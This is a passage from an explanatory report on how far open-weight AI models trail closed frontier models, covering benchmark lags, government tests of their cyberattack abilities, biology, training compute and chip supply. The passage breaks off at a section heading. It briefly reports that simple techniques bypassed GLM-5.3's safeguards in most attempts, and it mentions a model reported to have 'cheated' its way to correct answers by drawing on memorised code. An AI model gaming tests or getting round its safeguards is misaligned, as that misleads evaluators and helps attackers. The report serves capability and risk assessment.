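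A richer set-up would raise most scores, but it would change the measured lag only if it raised some models' scores more than others'. SWE-bench Verified gives a limited check of this. DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4-Pro, and Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Review* (2026) reports 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro scored nearly seven points lower, at 74%, and Opus 4.6 about two points lower, at 79%, so a near-tie became a five-point gap. On GPQA Diamond, where the model only answers questions, CAISI's result for V4-Pro agrees with DeepSeek's.

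Fixed test conditions may lengthen the measured lag of a model like V4-Pro, which gets some of its ability from longer reasoning and may run out of tokens sooner. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have tuned its own set-up to the test. Either way, the effect on SWE-bench is far too small to explain a 34-point gap on PortBench, unless PortBench's larger task greatly increased the effect.

### The matching rule, and Llama 3.1-405B

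Even on the same tests, estimates depend on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another. On the ECI, V4-Pro's point estimate was slightly below GPT-5's, which put it 8.5 months behind. If scores within one point counted as equal, V4-Pro would match GPT-5 and its lag would be measured from a later model, giving 6.5 months from GPT-5 Pro or 5.2 months from Gemini 3 Pro. A more lenient rule also shortens Epoch AI's average lag for early 2026 by two months.

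Estimates differ much more for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. Raschka finds it was 71 days behind. According to *LLaMa* (2024), a set of study notes, open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-4 on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval (a test of short programming problems). Epoch's 2024 report gives the same figure.

The 16-month figure is a forward-looking lag, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the arrival of a model that matched it, while the 71-day figure is a backward-looking lag, counted from GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The two starting points are 14 months apart because GPT-4 dominated for so long and its successors improved so little.

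Each figure is also biased in its own direction. The 16-month figure overstates Llama 3.1-405B's lag, because the model was well ahead of the original GPT-4. It scored 2 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on HumanEval. Even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 on HumanEval by more than five points.

The backward-looking lag in July 2024 was probably longer than 71 days, and certainly shorter than 16 months. Raschka's series begins in May 2024, so it can't match a model to any earlier closed one, and 71 days is about the longest lag it could show for a model released that July. SemiAnalysis also found that Llama 3.1-405B had not caught up with GPT-4o. On its composite of tests from the period, Llama 3.1-405B scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 that December.

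### Models that closed developers hold back

All these estimates count from public releases. How much that understates a closed developer's lead depends on how long each side waits between finishing a model and releasing it:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

SemiAnalysis reports waits of 218 days before the release of GPT-4 and 114 days before the release of Claude Mythos. Such waits would add 3.7 to 7.2 months to the lag if the follower released its model immediately, or 1.7 to 5.2 months if the follower waited two months. If OpenAI had waited 114 to 218 days to release GPT-5, V4-Pro's lag would grow from 8.5 months to between 12 and 16, before subtracting DeepSeek's own wait.

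OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it nearly four months later. On Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass o3, on 27 January 2026. That is 9.4 months after o3's release but 13.2 months after its announcement, assuming that the version OpenAI announced was as capable as the one it later sold.

For some purposes, the lag should include the follower's wait before release. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, described how the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 raised fears that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before the world's software was ready for it. People with that fear want to know the time from when the leader has an ability to when anyone can download a model with it, which is the lag between releases plus the leader's whole wait before release. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index 148 days after Fable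 5 came out. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was at least as capable by Anthropic's own scores, 63 days before Fable 5 came out, so catching up took at least 211 days from that announcement, and longer from the end of training.

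## Is the lag different for cyberattack capabilities?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which is close to the general lag. For individual models, though, the hacking lag and the general lag can differ by months. In April 2026, two closed models became much better at attacking software and networks. By mid-October, an open-weight model was close to them at writing attack code but still well behind on the broadest cyber index.

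### Why a general average can mislead

Of two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 was stronger at cyberattack tasks than its overall capabilities would predict, and Kimi K3 was weaker. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall capabilities to a US model six months older, but its cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world overall in July, but in a government test that month it never reached the top level of a hacking benchmark that leading US models reached about half the time.

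Researchers have measured cyber skills better than any other dangerous ability, partly because a computer can test whether an exploit works. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended. Nobody can automatically check a model's advice on making a pathogen. Governments have also paid for the work. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, and cyber is one of the areas CAISI regularly tests.

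Tests of cyberattack capabilities become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes how the strongest models are outpacing earlier benchmarks, which set isolated puzzles or asked models to find flaws that developers had already fixed.

### The UK study of July 2026

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to learn how it works. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually need ten years' experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

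On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same counterparts when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network with flaws planted in it. A model starts with access to the network and must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

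V4-Pro did worse on the range, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier there by more than seven months, so AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a stall has two possible causes. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. For judging the danger, the cause matters less than the fact that the attack stopped. The longer lag also fits the pattern on general tests, where followers do worst on long agentic work. But the ranges are easier than real networks in one respect, since nobody defends them and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

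AISI also did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so the study probably underestimates them slightly. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the April jump, and AISI warns that this does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat that jump.

### Did the cyber lag shrink?

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The fall to four to seven months may not mean that open-weight models were catching up, because closed models were also improving faster.

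AISI measures cyberattack capability with a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower rate, a lag of six to ten months means that the leader can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the follower can. At the faster rate, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so the gap in ability did not shrink even though the lag in months did.

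The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. A lag in months doesn't account for price, but an attacker who can run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Opus run may make up for some lack of skill.

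### Two other estimates

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also measures time horizons for hacking. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of just over three hours. GLM-5, a Z.ai model that came before GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The horizon has doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading closed models could.

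That study also found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for each task it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's rate of progress, that gain equals about ten months, which is more than GLM-5's whole lag. Two testers with different token budgets could therefore disagree by months about the same model.

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. It uses a modified version of the method behind the general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, matching the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

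| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | Not published | 6 to 10 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
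| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, yet its lag is longer than most of the lags for GLM-5.2. Differences between the tests may explain part of this. The April jump probably explains more, because a trailing model now has to improve much more to match the next closed model.

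### The April 2026 jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. AISI counts their gains among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Both models went well beyond the trend of doubling every 4.7 months. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI could not yet tell whether progress had become permanently faster.

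The jump is clearest on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Models try to build the most powerful exploit they can from each of 41 recent, already fixed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The score is based on how many stages a model reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code on the target. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%.

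Kimi K3 was the first strong open-weight candidate after the jump. The two governments' institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had reported a score of 21% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, presumably with a slightly different set-up.) Kimi K3 did not reach the top stage, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

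On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

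At a success rate of one in ten, which is a rough estimate, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two using the best closed model. Failed attempts matter little on a range without defenders, but on a real network the first few might alert someone.

The joint assessment does not give the lag in months, but other results allow an estimate. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to Opus 4.6, released in early February, but it fell short of GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. Kimi K3 was therefore about three to six months behind at Moonshot's deadline. This estimate is rough because the institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3, given how they had to host it, and because its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

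Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits for such a strong model. The Decoder notes that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training data would contain many examples of Claude's programming but few of its attack skills. This is a hypothesis, and Moonshot could also have put less effort into cyber capabilities.

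### Has an open-weight model matched the jump?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploit-building benchmarks, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to write exploits had more than doubled, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. If its ExploitBench score also more than doubled, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43% on CAISI's July scale, slightly above GPT-5.5.

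Anthropic reached a similar view in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests but did not match it. Anthropic had a decision of its own to justify, but as a competitor of Z.ai it also had a commercial reason to play down GLM-5.3's strength.

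Two other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 lags further behind. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts it level with closed models from January or February, before the April jump. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3 was announced, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

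Irregular also found that a model's memory of its training data can distort these scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, it had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes an inserted change easier to spot. Closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

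The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish having an ability from having it reliably. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model therefore had the ability that made Mythos Preview alarming within about five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. But by 16 October, more than six months after that announcement, no open-weight model had matched the April models on Epoch's broader index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so that estimate does not cover it.

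### What developers hold back

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model so that it could test and strengthen its safeguards. It attributed the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence after tests with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement.

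A two-week delay adds little to a lag counted to the release of the weights, compared with the other uncertainties. The safeguards did not add much either. Z.ai screens requests and monitors the model's work only on its own service. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

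Someone without special access may get more hacking help from an open-weight model than from a closed model that scores much higher. The US models were tested with their external filters off, but the public gets the filtered versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, though it never refused to build an exploit when the prompt stated no bad purpose.

AISI's figures measure only the lag between release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the welfare effects of releasing weights, distinguishes between that lag, the time capable attackers need to find an adequate substitute, and the attacks that actually happen.

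Moonshot went further than Z.ai and weakened the model itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of work, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

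Of the 57.5-point improvement, 48 points remained, presumably because a model that gets better at programming and long tasks also gets better at hacking. Z.ai had a similar experience with GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

Moonshot's choice means a released model's cyber lag can overstate how far behind its developer is. Moonshot could have released a model that was better at hacking on the same day, and another developer with similar resources might do so. Leaving out training material may also be harder for others to undo than a trained refusal, since they would have to teach the model the missing skill instead of unlocking it. But anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable practice tasks can try.

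### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. SaferAI, a research group, estimated that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks, and recorded no refusals, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions. The model answered them less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than US models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag. They do suggest that in biology, as in cyber, a shorter lag in ability would come with weaker safeguards.

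## How large is the gap in computing power?

Open-weight and Chinese developers trail the leading closed labs by months in ability, but by a factor of ten or more in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5 and little more than a hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. These are all estimates, and some of the training figures could be off by a factor of 30.

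### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from other public information. *Estimation* explains Epoch AI's method.

When a developer has said which chips it used and for how long, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the chip-time by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed reached in practice, usually 30% to 50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that an early image model took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 performs up to 125 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so at 30% of that speed, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

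If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, a simpler formula works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

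Most large open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives one trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so the formula yields 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). That raises the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch's published figure of 5.8 × 10²⁴.

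The formula covers only this main stage, called pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Epoch puts Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, at 4.2 × 10²⁴, 40% more than K2's pre-training. Epoch's figure for K2.5 seems to leave out this extra computation, so the true total is probably higher.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These estimates can't show whether one developer gets more ability out of its compute than another, because the method is based on the assumption that they all get about the same. Epoch advises leaving them out of such comparisons.

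The label on each figure shows its 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31.

### Ten times, or a hundred

The table sets Epoch AI's compute estimates beside its May 2026 capability scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 90% margin | Compute relative to Kimi K2.5 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
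| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | ×10 | 3.6 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | ×10 | 5.7 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | ×31 | 86 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | ×31 | 11 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | ×31 | 2.6 | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | ×10 | 0.7 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | ×10 | 1 | 148.2 |

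Kimi K2.5 used about 28% of GPT-4's compute but scored 22 points higher. It was more than 34 months behind in compute, compared with 5.7 months in ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

Comparisons with Grok 4 make the gap look larger than it is. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Grok 4, and Epoch AI suspects in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Grok 3 and Grok 4 got unusually little from their compute. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison and puts the gap at about elevenfold. The gap was similar for an older pair of models, as Epoch guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times the compute of DeepSeek-R1.

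If the errors in the two estimates are independent, Grok 4 could have used anywhere from about 1.4 to more than 5,000 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. On the same assumption, there is about a three in four chance that K2.5 used less compute than GPT-4. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, since Moonshot published the model size and data figures behind the K2.5 estimate. The GPT-4 estimate is weaker. Epoch labels it "likely" in its table but uses it as an example of a speculative estimate on its methodology page, because it relies on second-hand reports.

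Small training runs also occur outside China. OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, close to the amount used for Chinese models of the same period.

### Llama 3.1-405B, and the larger models of 2026

One open-weight model, Llama 3.1-405B, matched its closed contemporaries in compute. Its total was nearly twice GPT-4's, which would put it at around 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about seven times Kimi K2.5's and more than Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

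Meta could do this because it owned the chips, but it gained little from doing so. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, which beat Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. DeepSeek had redesigned how the model stores and looks up earlier text, improved how it divides work among its expert subnetworks, and trained it to predict several tokens at once.

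Kimi K3 was the first Chinese open-weight model to approach that scale. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, confirms that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. Of K3's 2.78 trillion parameters, 104.2 billion are active, more than twice as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro's 49 billion, as genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, points out. With no token count for either model, the formula can give only a range:

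| If the developer used | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 30.5 trillion tokens, as for Kimi K2.5 | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

Under the middle assumption, K3's pre-training used about as much compute as GPT-4's had 40 months earlier. Matching GPT-5's compute would have taken more than 100 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro shares K3's base model, so its pre-training used the same amount. Qwen4-Max is closed, so outsiders can't count its parameters. Even a known size wouldn't reliably indicate performance, since its predecessor, Qwen3-Max, used about three times the compute of Alibaba's smaller open-weight Qwen3 Thinking and scored no higher.

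Moonshot scaled up deliberately. In its technical report, it argues that open developers had kept refining the later training stages on base models of about one trillion parameters, which would make them converge on one another while the best closed models pulled away. K3 also turned compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If K3 used about six times K2's compute, the two gains together were equivalent to roughly a sixteenfold increase in compute. scaling01 doubted that size alone would lift K3 above the existing trend, because the two recent changes of pace, with reasoning models in 2024 and agents in late 2025, had nothing to do with model size.

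### Why a tenth of the compute can be enough

Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency. Epoch estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about a factor of three each year.

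A threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability compounds to about 23-fold over the 34 months between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5. K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP was therefore equivalent to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used with 2023 methods. That is more than six times GPT-4's compute, easily enough to explain why K2.5 is the better model.

Efficiency gains of threefold a year don't explain why K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, because OpenAI had most of the same improvements available. Over the 173 days between the two releases, that rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7, which leaves nearly sevenfold of the elevenfold gap. Distillation could explain much of the rest, since Epoch guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. The gap may also be smaller than elevenfold, given the margin of error in the GPT-5 estimate, and if K2.5 was tuned more heavily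 to public benchmarks, it would look closer to GPT-5 than it is.

Comparing single training runs also leaves out most of what developers use their chips for. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, including trial runs that failed. A follower can skip some experiments by learning from published work which ideas succeed, though MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final runs.

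Reinforcement learning is another hidden use of computing power. To train and evaluate K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model can practise tasks. It also trained nine teacher models, then merged their skills into one model.

Then there is the compute for serving customers. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of it.

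For these reasons Epoch considers a developer's total compute budget a better measure than its largest training run, but it has much less data on total budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Anthropic's spending has since grown to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

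### Chips in the United States and China

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which began shipping in 2022. One H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same rated processing power as one H100.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone holds around 5 million.

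National totals overstate the computing power the leading US developers had, because cloud companies own most American chips and use them for many other things. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. That is still two to three times Epoch's estimate of China's entire share.

US export controls bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers still bring many in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is close to the low end of that range.

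China's legal imports of AI chips have shrunk. In August, TrendForce expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year and called deliveries of Nvidia's H200, which China might let in, highly uncertain (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

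Huawei's output is small by world standards, despite its success in its home market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million. That puts Huawei's total at under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), uses more generous production figures and also arrives at 4%. Google's custom chips add to the imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

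Huawei's main constraint in the short run is memory. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch expects only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, about 510,000 to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and the other 750,000 to use a slower kind. Huawei's best chip this year does half the arithmetic of an H100 on paper, and probably less in practice because its software is less mature.

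These limits constrain a single training run less than one might expect. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 30% of top speed, all of Horinger could complete a run the size of Kimi K2.5's in under three days, GPT-5's in about a month and Grok 4's in about eight months. Huawei's software would lengthen those times. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If each was worth half an H100, a K2.5-sized run would take about nine days, so the claim is plausible in terms of raw computing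 power.

China therefore has the hardware for a much larger training run than any its developers have disclosed. A developer that attempted one would have to divert chips from experiments and paying customers for months.

### Running a model at home

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card could run models as capable as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its list of research on open models, which runs to 29 October 2026, contains no newer estimate.

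The best open-weight models have meanwhile moved well out of reach of such hardware. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic, but the computer still has to hold every parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.56 terabytes would fill nearly 50 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. What runs at home is a much smaller model, often one that a developer has distilled from a large one. Epoch gives these results for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its outputs, in per cent:

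| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 32B model fits on one gaming card when compressed. It scores three points below its teacher on MATH but more than nine below on GPQA, which also tests knowledge. Smaller models do much worse on the harder tests. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability. Models that run on home hardware probably gain narrow skills soon after frontier models do, and broad knowledge later.

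A model does not need to run on a gaming card to be misused, because someone who wants the full model can rent a server to run it.

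## What lets followers catch up, and what could lengthen the lag?

A developer with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay within months of them because it does not have to discover everything itself. It can read published research, see which ideas work for others, hire experienced people and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. By November 2026 Chinese developers were finding it harder to train on US models and to rent American chips abroad. Most forecasters expect the lag to stay about the same or lengthen, although forecasts in both directions have been wrong before.

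### Published methods

A source of progress can explain why followers keep up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Epoch AI points out that if both sides gain equally from a new method, a tenfold difference in computing power stays tenfold.

Published research only partly meets that condition. Chinese developers publish much of their research. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning procedure that scores each of a model's attempts at a problem against the average of its other attempts. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks Chinese developers benefit immensely from building on one another's work, because good methods spread quickly. Lambert says technical secrets travel more slowly in Silicon Valley, through conversations between friends at rival companies.

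But the leaders read the same papers. mtslive notes in *America First* that several techniques pioneered in China have become central to US models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on top of Chinese open models.

### Knowing that something works

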